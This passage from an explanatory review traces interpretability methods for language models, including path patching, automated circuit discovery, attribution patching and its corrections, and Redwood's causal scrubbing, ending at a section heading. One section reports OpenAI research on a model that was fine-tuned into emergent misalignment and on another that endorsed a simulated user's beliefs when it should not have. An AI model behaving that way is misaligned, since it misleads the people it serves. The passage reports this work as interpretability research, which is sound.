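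It did lead to the correct prediction that, if the model relies on repetition, repeating the other name as well should cause more errors. Adding "Mary had a good day" before "John gave a bottle of milk to" raised the error rate from 0.7 to 23.4 percent, while an extra mention of John did not raise it.

Redwood researchers soon turned the procedure into a general test. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, start from a claim that only certain paths through a network matter. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, that each add their result to the stream:

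G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path to the output. Giving each copy its own label yields

G(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀.

Suppose someone claims that f₁ makes no use of what f₀ computes. Then x₃ should not matter, and a researcher can replace x₃ with a different input, keep the other three, and see whether the output changes. The score compares the average change from replacing only the supposedly unimportant copies with the average change from replacing them all:

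share explained = 1 − (change from the unimportant paths) / (change from all paths)

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied this to induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. For example, they help a model predict "athan" after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N". The simplest version of the standard explanation, from Anthropic's 2021 framework paper, accounted for only 28.2 percent of the effect in a small two-layer model. Adding paths to the explanation step by step raised this to 73.5 percent. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also showed that their quantity is the same as Pearl's path-specific effect, and that causal tracing is the special case in which the second input is a noisy copy of the first.

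### Automating the search

Both Redwood papers relied on people to decide what to patch next. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated this step with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats the model as a graph whose connections link heads and MLPs:

1. Start at the output and list the connections that lead into it.
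2. Replace what one connection carries with its value on a corrupted prompt.
3. If the model's predictions move by less than a chosen threshold, delete the connection for good. Otherwise keep it.
4. Do the same for every earlier component, working back to the input.

One test of ACDC used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 connections, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

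That is a good result for one task, but the algorithm was not robust. Its success varied with the choice of corrupted prompts and measure, and in one case with the order it tried the connections. On two tiny transformers that researchers had built to run known algorithms, it did poorly with corrupted prompts but recovered the circuits perfectly with zero ablation. It is also slow because it tests connections one at a time, and each test needs a new run.

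### How the names came to overlap

By 2023 the literature had at least six names for closely related operations:

| Name | Early use | Original meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Causal mediation analysis | Vig and colleagues, 2020 | Measuring how much of an effect passes through a neuron or head |
| Interchange intervention | Geiger and colleagues, 2020 | Swapping a value and checking the result against an algorithm |
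| Causal tracing | Meng and colleagues, 2022 | Restoring a clean activation in a run with noise |
| Path patching | Wang and colleagues, 2022 | Patching one component's direct effect on another |
| Resample ablation | Redwood's work on causal scrubbing, 2022 | Replacing an activation with its value on another input |
| Activation patching | Redwood and Neel Nanda, 2022 | Copying an activation between runs, for any purpose |

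The names in the first three rows come from academic researchers, and the other three spread through the safety community. Wang and colleagues use "activation patching" in their paper's appendix as an ordinary term, without citing a source. A year later, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) had the phrase in its subtitle. That paper examined a version of the method that patches only some directions of an activation.

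Authors also renamed older work. Matthew Finlayson and colleagues studied grammatical agreement in language models in 2021. Meng and colleagues describe the study's method as similar to Vig's mediation analysis, while Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe it as activation patching. *The Same But Different* (2024), which compares how models handle different languages, cites Vig's paper, among others, for path patching, although Vig's paper does not cover paths. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against the term "causal tracing" because some people use it for the noise method and others for any patch of clean activations into a corrupted run.

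### Did the safety community borrow or reinvent?

Saphra and Wiegreffe describe two communities that studied the same models with little contact. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had analysed the internals of language models since about 2016 and had a workshop, BlackboxNLP, from 2018. The other community grew out of work on image models at OpenAI, where Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability". Several members of that team moved to Anthropic and turned to language models in 2021. Many people joined this community from outside NLP because they worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Until mid-2023 they mostly wrote on blogs and forums, and some opposed formal publication for fear of speeding up progress in AI capabilities.

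Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, argued in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023), a series of forum posts, that interpretability researchers in AI safety were isolated and often repeated or renamed academic work. NLP researchers made similar complaints on social media. Belinkov objected that one paper left out about five years of earlier research, and Jacob Andreas of MIT joked about the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Redwood's post on causal scrubbing also omitted a closely related academic method.

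The papers on patching itself, though, suggest borrowing more than separate invention. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that path patching generalises Vig's use of mediation analysis, and they cited Meng's paper and a 2021 paper by Geiger's group. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compared their method with Vig's and Geiger's at length. Nanda's guide to the field credited activation patching to Meng's paper. Saphra and Wiegreffe consider that date two years too late, and Meng and colleagues named Vig's paper as their source. The complaints that Saphra and Wiegreffe quote are mostly about other subjects, such as probing, word vectors and controlling models through their representations.

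Citations also went in the other direction. Meng and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2021 framework, and an AI alignment grant from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, helped pay for their work. The first version of their paper dates from February 2022, but the current version also cites a sequel, so any given citation may have been added later.

Defenders of the newer community replied that its detailed accounts of mechanisms gave deeper insight into models, according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey that considers the dispute ultimately productive. The indirect object circuit is a fair example, because Vig's study had ranked heads by their effect, whereas Redwood described what each group of heads does and tested whether the list was complete. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that the isolation was mutual, because many NLP researchers did not know about the forums.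 They credit the newcomers with much of the field's popularity. But they also report that Nanda conceded, in a panel discussion at the 2023 BlackboxNLP workshop, that mechanistic researchers had begun to engage with general machine learning conferences but not with the specialised NLP venues.

The charge of reinvention therefore applies better to the safety community's interpretability research in general than to patching. NLP researchers had already documented the method. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a 2021 survey, explained Vig's indirect effect more than a year before Redwood's paper.

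### Who moved where

The methods spread through people as well as papers. Nanda, who had worked at Anthropic and later joined Google DeepMind, gave feedback on Redwood's indirect object paper. Arthur Conmy co-wrote that paper at Redwood in 2022. He listed himself as independent on the 2023 ACDC paper, which grew partly out of work at Redwood, and he was at Google DeepMind by January 2025. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, another ACDC author, had worked on causal scrubbing and was at FAR AI, a nonprofit, by the time that paper came out.

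Researchers also moved from academic groups to the labs. Samuel Marks was a postdoctoral researcher at Northeastern with David Bau, who co-wrote the ROME paper, before he joined Anthropic. Aryaman Arora moved in the opposite direction, co-writing Redwood's 2023 paper on path patching and a year later publishing a benchmark for causal methods with Christopher Potts, who had helped introduce interchange interventions at Stanford.

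These moves show that the labs employed people who knew how to patch, but not that those people patched anything there. Citations are also limited evidence, because an author may add one at a reviewer's request or omit one after learning a method from a colleague or a tutorial. Acknowledgements seldom specify what the help was. Both Redwood papers thank Casper for feedback, which may or may not have concerned the earlier literature. A lab that uses a method internally and publishes nothing leaves no citations to count.

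## Attribution patching: a method that passed between labs and academia

Activation patching requires a separate model run for each activation tested. That is practical for the 168 patches of the John and Mary experiment, but not for a detailed search of a large model. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 25 attention heads each, so testing every head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. Testing every neuron in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, on a 1,024-token prompt would take about 2.7 billion runs, a count that Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) give as their motivation in *AtP*.

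Attribution patching estimates all of these results from three passes through the model. It began as a project at Anthropic. University and independent researchers then developed it, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI published work that uses it.

### Deriving the estimate

Let m(a) be the logit difference on the corrupted prompt when one chosen activation has the value a. A patch changes that activation from a_corr to a_clean, and its true effect is m(a_clean) − m(a_corr). A first-order Taylor expansion replaces the function m with the straight line that touches it at a_corr:

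m(a_clean) ≈ m(a_corr) + (a_clean − a_corr) · ∇m(a_corr)

Here ∇m(a_corr) is the gradient on the corrupted run, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Subtracting m(a_corr) from both sides gives the estimate:

effect of the patch ≈ (a_clean − a_corr) · ∇m(a_corr)

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save every activation.
2. Do the same on the corrupted prompt.
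3. Make one backward pass from the corrupted run's logit difference, which gives the gradient for every activation.
4. For each activation, multiply the difference between the two runs by the gradient.

The last step is only arithmetic on saved numbers. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the whole procedure takes about as much as four forward passes. Dividing 120,000 by 4 gives Nanda's estimate of a 30,000-fold reduction in compute for GPT-2 XL. He admits the comparison is somewhat unfair, because a sensible researcher would patch whole layers first, then subdivide only the ones that mattered.

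The estimates are also additive, so a head's total is the sum of its estimates at each position, and an attention layer's total is the sum over its heads. Researchers can use the same three passes to estimate path patching for every pair of components, by multiplying the change in the earlier component's output by the gradient at the later component's input.

### A good estimate and a bad one

An invented example shows when the straight line is a good substitute. Suppose that a head's attention to the word "Mary" has a weight w between 0 and 1, which depends on a score s:

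w = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

This S-shaped curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. Attention weights follow it when one score varies and the others stay fixed. If the head contributes 6w to the logit difference, the gradient with respect to s is 6w(1 − w).

If the score is 0 on the corrupted prompt and 0.4 on the clean one, the gradient is 1.5 and the estimate is 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.60. An actual patch raises w from 0.500 to 0.599, which adds 0.59 to the logit difference, almost exactly the estimated amount.

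Now let the score be −6 on the corrupted prompt and 2 on the clean one. Patching in the clean score raises w from 0.002 to 0.881 and adds 5.27 to the logit difference. But the curve is saturated, or almost flat, at −6, where the gradient is only 0.0148, so the estimate is 8 × 0.0148 = 0.12, which misses 98 percent of the effect. The error also depends on the direction of the patch. Copying the corrupted score into the clean run uses the gradient at 2 and gives an estimate of −5.04, close to the true effect of −5.27.

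When Nanda compared the estimates with real patches on GPT-2 Small, they matched well for the outputs of attention heads and for most layers, but poorly for the first MLP and for the whole residual stream. Patching the whole stream is a large change, and the model also rescales the stream to a standard length before each layer, which a gradient approximates poorly when the entire vector changes. Nanda had expected the estimates to be almost perfect for patches near the last layer, because so little computation remains after them, but the rescaling made those estimates inaccurate too.

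A straight-line estimate also misses any effect that requires two activations to change together. Ordinary activation patching misses them too when it patches one activation at a time, and Nanda argues that attribution patching mostly fails in the same cases as activation patching. The saturated head is an exception, since activation patching finds it easily.

### From Anthropic to a hackathon

Nanda did the original work on attribution patching at Anthropic in February and March 2022. Chris Olah, who mentored him there, helped him come up with the idea and suggested looking at gradients. Nanda also drew on a university group's work, Meng and colleagues' research on causal tracing, which had introduced him to activation patching. After leaving Anthropic, he published the method with working code, described the project as incomplete, and invited others to continue it.

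Kramár and colleagues trace the formula for attribution patching to papers from 2016 and 2017 on pruning, which means deleting parts of a network so that it takes less compute to run. Nanda's contribution was to use the formula to approximate activation patching. He knew of other ways to score activations with gradients but had not come across any that did this.

The first major extension came from outside the labs. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) built on a prototype from a hackathon at ARENA, a training programme for people entering AI safety research. Aaquib Syed was at the University of Maryland, and Can Rager and Arthur Conmy were independent. Their method, edge attribution patching, scores every connection between components and keeps those with the largest scores. Conmy had also co-written ACDC, which tests connections one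 at a time with real patches. The new method was better than ACDC at recovering circuits that people had found by hand on two of three tasks, and it needed far less compute.

It did so even though its individual estimates were poor. Syed and colleagues compared them with real patches on a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates explained only 27 percent of the variation in the true effects and were about twice as large as those effects. Evidently, the method can rank important connections near the top without measuring them accurately. Syed and colleagues recommended using the estimates to discard most connections and then running ACDC on the rest.

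They also found that the method fails completely with KL divergence, the metric the ACDC paper had recommended. KL divergence measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the undisturbed run. Before any intervention it is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is also zero, and so is every estimate.

### Averaging the gradient along the way

A natural remedy for a flat gradient is to measure it at several points between the two runs. Integrated gradients, an existing method for scoring a model's inputs, does this, and Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined it with edge attribution patching. With K points, the estimate becomes

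(a_clean − a_corr) · (average of the gradients at K points between corrupted and clean)

For the saturated head, five equally spaced points from −4.4 to 2 give an estimate of 5.66, much closer to the true 5.27 than the earlier 0.12. Hanna and colleagues blend the two prompts' input vectors instead of moving each activation separately, so the same five runs cover every connection. Blending also makes KL divergence usable, because its gradient is no longer zero.

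They tested circuits for six tasks in GPT-2 Small by replacing every connection outside the circuit with its corrupted value. The new circuits were at least as faithful as those from plain edge attribution patching on all six tasks. The difference was large for subject-verb agreement, where the plain method's circuits did not work at all until they included 1,000 connections. The plain method had missed the connection from the input to the first MLP, one of the places where Nanda had found the approximation to be bad.

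Averaging only partly solved the problem. On sentences like the one about John and Mary, with the logit difference as the measure, both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits found with real patches quickly passed 0.8. Averaging helped mainly by ranking the most important connections better, and it did not consistently reduce the total estimation error.

Hanna and colleagues' results also weaken the earlier evidence for edge attribution patching, which was based on overlap with circuits found by hand. Two circuits can share many components and still behave differently. The circuits for naming a word's category and for naming a capital's country had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the country task, but the country circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task.

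The researchers worked at the University of Amsterdam and the Technion, but the project had links to the labs. An OpenAI fellowship partly supported Michael Hanna, and the researchers thanked Nanda in the paper for suggesting comparisons.

### Sparse feature circuits

SAE features are easier to interpret than heads or neurons but far more numerous, so an estimate that takes little compute is more useful for them. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) applied attribution patching to features in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The team worked mostly at Northeastern, MIT and the Technion, and Rager had also worked on the edge attribution project.

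"Sparse Feature Circuits" treated each SAE feature as a component of the model, along with an error term for whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Plain attribution patching was accurate for most features but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream, so the paper averaged gradients over ten points. For subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 features and error terms explained most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. The comparison somewhat favors the features, because a single error term can contain a lot of information. Removing the error terms from the residual stream severely damaged the circuits.

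Marks and colleagues then used a circuit to repair a classifier. They trained it to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so it could succeed by detecting gender. Attribution patching produced a circuit of 67 features. A person read examples of text that activated each one, judged 55 of them irrelevant to the profession, and removed those. The researchers then tested the classifier on equal numbers of men and women in each profession:

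| Classifier | Accuracy on profession (%) | Agreement with gender (%) | Accuracy on the worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| After further training on the original data | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data from the start | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The repair used no labelled biographies of female professors or male nurses. It is one of the clearer practical successes of these methods, although it addressed only one bias in a tiny model. Marks and colleagues also didn't need pairs of prompts for this experiment, because they estimated the effect of setting each feature to zero.

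### Google DeepMind's AtP*

Google DeepMind, which Nanda had joined by then, published the first systematic study of attribution patching in March 2024. János Kramár, who led the study, had already commented on a draft of Syed and colleagues' paper. Kramár and colleagues assume that researchers will use the estimates to shortlist components and then check the shortlist with real patches. This check exposes components that were wrongly included, but those wrongly left out may never be found, so the team looked for causes of such omissions and found two.

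Saturated attention is the first cause, as in the example above. An attention head computes its scores by comparing a query vector at the current token with key vectors at earlier tokens. AtP*, the improved method, recalculates the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. In the example, multiplying the true change in w, 0.878, by the gradient with respect to w, 6, gives the exact answer, 5.27. Recalculating the weights for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two ordinary runs.

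The second cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later components. Suppose the direct effect is 2.0 and the indirect effect is −1.8, so the true total is 0.2. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10 percent, the estimate is 2.0 − 1.98 = 0.02, a tenth of the true value. GradDrop fixes this by repeating the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averaging the absolute values of the estimates with a small correction. When the blocked layer is the one that carries the indirect effect, nothing cancels the direct effect and the estimate for that pass is 2.0. In a ten-layer model where one layer carries the whole indirect effect, the average would be about 0.24.

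Kramár and colleagues tested the methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, counting how many runs each method needed to find and confirm the components with the largest effects. Plain attribution patching needed far fewer runs than every alternative they tried, including patching components in groups, and AtP* needed fewer still. The attention fix greatly reduced the number of missed queries and keys, and with both fixes the method missed only a small minority of the important components. The estimates were only somewhat less effective for two unrelated pieces of text than for carefully matched prompts.

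GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt. They therefore recommend the full AtP* for a single pair of prompts. Over many prompts, they recommend the attention fix alone for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons. They also offer a statistical check that patches random groups of the components left off the shortlist and uses the results to calculate an upper limit on the largest effect the shortlist is likely to have missed.

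The study measures only how well attribution patching finds important components. It does not assess how closely the estimates match the size of those components' effects. It used open models and does not show that DeepMind applied AtP* to its own products.

### OpenAI's latent attribution

OpenAI researchers used the method to investigate misbehaviour. Their earlier approach compared a model before and after a problematic round of fine-tuning and selected the SAE features whose activations had changed most. This required two closely related models, and a feature can change a lot without causing the behaviour. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) instead selected features, which OpenAI calls "latents", by their estimated effect in one model.

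They start from a prompt and a completion C that shows the behaviour. Let a_t be the model's activation vector at token t of the prompt, dᵢ the direction of feature i, and ā the average activation over a large set of prompts. L is the model's loss on C, which is higher when the model considers C less likely. The exact test is a mean ablation, which sets the amount of activation along dᵢ to its average and measures the change in loss:

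ΔL = L(with a_t · dᵢ replaced by ā · dᵢ) − L(unchanged)

This would take a separate run for each feature, and OpenAI's SAE typically has about 2 million. If g_t is the gradient of the loss with respect to a_t, the first-order estimate is

ΔL ≈ −(g_t · dᵢ) × ((a_t − ā) · dᵢ)

For example, if the gradient along a feature's direction is −0.5 and the activation along that direction is 3 above average, the estimate is 1.5. This means that removing the feature should make the completion less likely, so the feature was promoting it. The estimate is large only for a feature that is unusually active and influences the completion. A gradient alone would also pick out features that could cause the behaviour but were not active on that prompt.

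Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged the estimate over the tokens of the prompt. They then subtracted the same average for a second completion of that prompt without the bad behaviour, so that influences common to both completions largely cancelled. They averaged these differences over many pairs of completions and kept the 100 features with the largest results.

The first case study used a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. The training also made it misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The researchers collected 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned completions. Many of the top features were associated with words such as "outrage", "murdering" and "fraudulent". The second case study used 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have.

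As a separate check, Dupre la Tour and Mossing steered with each feature. They suppressed it in the misbehaving model, or added it to a different model that behaved well, and had GPT-5 grade the new completions. In both case studies, the features chosen by attribution included more that could change the behaviour than the 100 chosen by activation difference did, and the average change was larger. This did not surprise them, because attribution selects for causal influence and activation difference does not.

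The same feature ranked first in both case studies. Adding it to the well-behaved model increased misalignment by 53 percent and undesirable validation by 40 percent, the largest increases of any feature tested. It activated most strongly on emotionally charged political commentary, and steering with it made the model's language aggressive and extreme, so the researchers called it the "provocative" feature. Steering shows that the feature can produce both behaviours. The claim that the model normally uses it for both depends on the attribution scores, which are approximate, but the two kinds of evidence agree.

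The work is direct evidence that a lab adopted the method from outside. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call their formula the standard one and cite Nanda, Marks and colleagues, and Syed and colleagues for it. They acknowledge that it performs poorly on the flat part of a curve and cite more accurate versions, but they chose the simple one.

### Correcting the estimate

The most recent improvements come from universities again. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analysed the error by adding the next term of the Taylor expansion. If δ is the change in the activation and H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the gradient itself changes, then

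true effect = ∇m · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Attribution patching keeps only the first term. Zhang and Wang add the second, which takes one extra backward pass per component. They also divide the size of the second term by the size of the first to get a reliability score. A score near 1 or above means the estimate may be badly wrong.

For the saturated head, the first term is 0.12 and the second is 0.47. The reliability score is about 4, so a researcher would know not to trust the estimate. But the corrected value of 0.59 is still far below 5.27, because the curve bends too much for two terms to describe it. Zhang and Wang divide the change into several steps and correct each one, which gives 5.52 with five steps.

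They measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. Some of their results are:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
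| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The correction worked very well for indirect objects in two of these models. In Pythia-410M, a single step overshot and more than doubled the error, and only smaller steps reduced it below its starting value. For factual recall, the correction made little difference, leaving an error of about half the range.

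In GPT-2, the corrected scores identified all 20 of the most important heads for indirect objects, compared with 19 for the plain method. One head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching, and the correction moved it up to 12th. Correcting only the components with a high reliability score can save time, and on this task it gave 97 percent of the improvement with 28 percent of the computation.

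Zhang and Wang found that most of the error came from the rest of the network's response to a patch, and little from curvature at the patched component. They concluded that local fixes, including the one in AtP*, are incomplete. But they left AtP* out of their main comparison because it scores different units, so the comparison does not show which method is more accurate in practice.

A more empirical follow-up, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), observed that the errors on a single prompt often have the same sign. Zhang and colleagues run real patches on a small sample of components, take the median error, and shift all the remaining estimates by that amount. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17 to 26 percent compared with using the same computing time for real patches of the components with the largest estimates.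 Errors also recur from prompt to prompt. For factual recall, where the second-order correction had helped least, corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error in estimates of components' average effects by 75 to 79 percent. Zhang and colleagues tested the single-prompt version on models with up to 32 billion parameters.

### Why the method spread

The most obvious reason attribution patching spread is that it takes less compute than activation patching. The amount of compute saved grows with the number of components, so it matters most to researchers with large models or large SAEs. OpenAI could not have tested each of 2 million features by steering, but testing 100 was practical.

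The method is also easy to implement. Standard machine learning software already computes gradients, and the rest is a subtraction and a multiplication. Researchers can change the baseline without changing the method. Nanda used a corrupted prompt, Marks and colleagues also used zero, and OpenAI used an average. Researchers also don't need a theory of what the network computes. Marks and colleagues contrast this with causal abstraction, which requires a hypothesis before the search begins.

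Most users also need only rough estimates. Nanda proposed the method as a way to generate hypotheses, Syed and colleagues suggested following it with ACDC, DeepMind followed it with real patches, and OpenAI followed it with steering. Because a slower test came second in each case, a moderately inaccurate ranking was still useful. This may explain why researchers kept using the plain formula after its faults had been documented. Researchers also use the more accurate versions. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), for example, averaged gradients over seven points to find which parts of a fine-tuned add-on mattered.

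Personal contacts probably also helped. Nanda wrote the first account and advised on AtP*, and three of the university and independent papers from 2023 and 2024 thank him. But the method did not depend on his involvement. OpenAI's researchers cited both his work and the university groups' work, and Zhang and Wang list Anthropic's later circuit tracing among the projects that build on the same approximation.

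## Causal scrubbing: a nonprofit's method and why few adopted it

Causal scrubbing, unlike attribution patching, requires the researcher to start with an explanation of how the network produces some behaviour. The researcher then replaces every activation whose replacement should not affect the behaviour if the explanation is right, and checks how much of the behaviour remains. Eight researchers at Redwood Research, the Berkeley nonprofit that had introduced path patching, published the method on the AI Alignment Forum in 2022. They expected to rely on it heavily in future work, but within months the team had stopped doing interpretability research, and few other groups adopted the method.

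Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* starts from the problem that each interpretability paper tested its explanation in its own way. To assess a result, readers had to understand both the explanation and the behaviour in depth, then use their own judgement. Redwood wanted an automatic test that would work for nearly any explanation and score its quality with a single number.

### A hypothesis in three parts

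A causal scrubbing hypothesis consists of:

- A graph of the model, whose nodes are computations such as attention heads. Researchers may redraw it, for example by splitting a head's output in two, as long as it still gives the same result on every input in the dataset.
- An interpretation graph, whose nodes are steps that a person can understand.
- A correspondence, which assigns each step to one node of the model graph.

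Under the hypothesis, any model node without a matching step is unimportant. The correspondence specifies only where the model represents a value. Unlike an alignment in causal abstraction, it has no rule for translating activations into values.

Redwood's example is a model that receives three numbers and outputs whether the first or the second is greater than 3. Nodes A, B and C each receive the numbers and pass their results to node D. According to the hypothesis, A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B does the same for the second, and D computes whether either check succeeded, while the third number and node C do not affect the output.

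The hypothesis permits two kinds of replacement. A node that represents a value can take its activation from any other input that gives the same value, and an unimportant node can take its activation from any input at all. For a run on (5, 6, 7), a researcher may therefore copy some activations from (8, 0, 4) but not others:

| Node | What it represents | On (5, 6, 7) | On (8, 0, 4) | Copying allowed? |
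|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First number is greater than 3 | True | True | Yes |
| B | Second number is greater than 3 | True | False | No |
| D | At least one of them is | True | True | Yes |
| C | Nothing relevant | – | – | Yes, from any input |

The same reasoning applies to each node's inputs. Only the first number should affect A, so the researcher may give A any second and third numbers.

### Resampling from the output back to the inputs

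Causal scrubbing makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows, all in the same run. The algorithm begins at the output and works backwards. For (5, 6, 7), one run could go as follows (all the inputs except Redwood's two are invented):

1. D should represent "true". Draw a random input for which that also holds, such as (8, 0, 4).
2. On (8, 0, 4), the first check succeeds and the second fails. A therefore needs an input whose first number is greater than 3, such as (4, 1, 9), and B needs one whose second number is 3 or less, such as (2, 3, 5). C can use any input.
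3. Only the 4 should matter to A, so take the other two numbers from a random input, which might give (4, 7, 0). In the same way, keep only the 3 for B, which might give (6, 3, 8).
4. Compute A, B and C from these numbers, pass the results to D, and compare the model's answer with the right answer for (5, 6, 7).

If the hypothesis is right, the model still answers "true", even though none of the original three numbers were used in the computation. If A actually depends on the third number, or D on C, the model will make mistakes in some runs.

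The researcher repeats the procedure many times and averages the loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the right answers. The score is

loss recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − normal loss)

where the baseline is, for example, the model's loss after someone has shuffled the right answers at random. A score of 100 percent means that scrubbing did no harm on average.

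A node may affect the output along several paths, so the algorithm treats each path separately and can use activations from a different input for each one. In the worst case, the running time grows exponentially with the size of the interpretation graph.

### Why Redwood resampled

Causal scrubbing always replaces an activation with its value on another input, never with zero or an average. Redwood argues that when people call a component unimportant, they usually mean that it carries no information relevant to the task, not that the model would work without it. Resampling the activation this way tests the claim about information, because the component normally produces such values, but the new one is unrelated to the current input.

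Zero and mean ablation can push the model into states it would never otherwise enter. If an activation is always either −1 or 1, its average is 0, and later components may respond unpredictably to a 0. Both methods also remove all variation in the activation. The Redwood team imagined a model that normally relies on component M2 but has learned to use M3 when M2 is switched off. Setting M2 to zero triggers the backup, so M2 looks unimportant. If M2 instead takes its value from another input, it still seems to be working but supplies the wrong information, and performance falls.

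### Results on parentheses

Redwood first tested an explanation of a three-layer transformer that judges whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. "(())" is balanced and "())(" is not. According to the explanation, two attention heads check that the string starts with an open parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds, and a third head checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. The team then added claims about how these heads get their information:

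| Claims tested | Loss recovered (%) |
|---|---|
| Which three heads matter, and what each checks | 93 |
| The same, plus how the first two heads get their counts | 88 |
| The same as the first row, plus how the third head gets its information | 84 |
| All of these | 72 |

Scores fell as the claims became more specific, because a more specific hypothesis allows more replacements. The last test could combine 51 different inputs in a single run.

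Redwood Research called the claims reasonably but not completely accurate. The scale makes them look better than they were. The model's normal loss was 0.0003, and shuffling the answers raised it to 4.30. In the last test, which covered the full explanation, the loss was 1.22, a score of 72 percent. About 26 percent of the strings were balanced, so a program that ignored the string and always gave a 26 percent chance of balance would have done better, with a loss of about 0.57 and a score of 87 percent. Members of the team later accepted that they should have reported this comparison. They still considered the result meaningful because the scrubbed model gives its wrong answers with great confidence, which raises the loss sharply.

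An explanation could also score high while missing a detail. The team's first explanation left out the check for an open parenthesis at the start and still scored 88 percent. Adding the check raised the score to 93 percent.

### Results on induction heads

The second test concerned induction heads in a two-layer language model, which are attention heads that continue repeated sequences. An attention head's queries and keys determine which tokens it attends to, and its values carry the information it copies from them. In the simplest explanation, the queries and values depend only on the tokens themselves, and the keys come from an earlier head that records which token came before each one.

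When the researchers replaced the outputs of the induction heads with those from unrelated text, the loss rose from 0.160 to 0.213. The scores in *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* are shares of that gap, in percent:

| Hypothesis | Queries only | Keys only | Values only | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest explanation | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
| Adds the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
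| Lets queries and keys depend on the last three tokens | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
| Also leaves several first-layer heads unscrubbed | 98 | 97 | 97 | 91 |
| Instead treats three of those heads as always attending to the current token, for queries | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |

The team preferred the last hypothesis to the one that scored 91 because it makes more definite claims about the mechanism. A researcher could always raise the score by claiming less. In the extreme case, the hypothesis that everything matters permits no replacements and scores 100.

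In this experiment, the method worked as its inventors intended. After each low score, they looked for something they had left out and found it. The initial score of 35 percent did not surprise specialists, though. When the team described the experiment to some of the researchers who wrote Anthropic's paper on induction heads, their predictions of the score were roughly right.

### The weaker result on indirect objects

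Causal scrubbing gave much worse results on the best-known circuit of the time, the 26 attention heads that GPT-2 Small uses to complete sentences about John and Mary. Mean ablation of everything outside the circuit had preserved 87 percent of the logit difference. Variengien, who had co-written the original paper on the circuit at Redwood, ran two versions of the new test on 100 examples. The first resampled every attention head outside the circuit but let all the MLPs work normally, and it preserved 50 percent of the logit difference. The second also specified many of the connections inside the circuit and preserved 22 percent. Results varied so much between sentences that the standard deviations were larger than the averages.

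Variengien gave two likely reasons for the drop from 87 to 50. Resampling does more damage than averaging here, because it inserts the wrong names. Causal scrubbing also selects paths, whereas the earlier test selected heads and so let a head in the circuit receive useful information along paths the explanation did not mention. He concluded that the explanation was worse than he had believed, but not bad enough to cast serious doubt on the paper's claims. The circuit was probably still one of the best small sets of paths for describing the behaviour, but many other paths also mattered.

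### False hypotheses that pass

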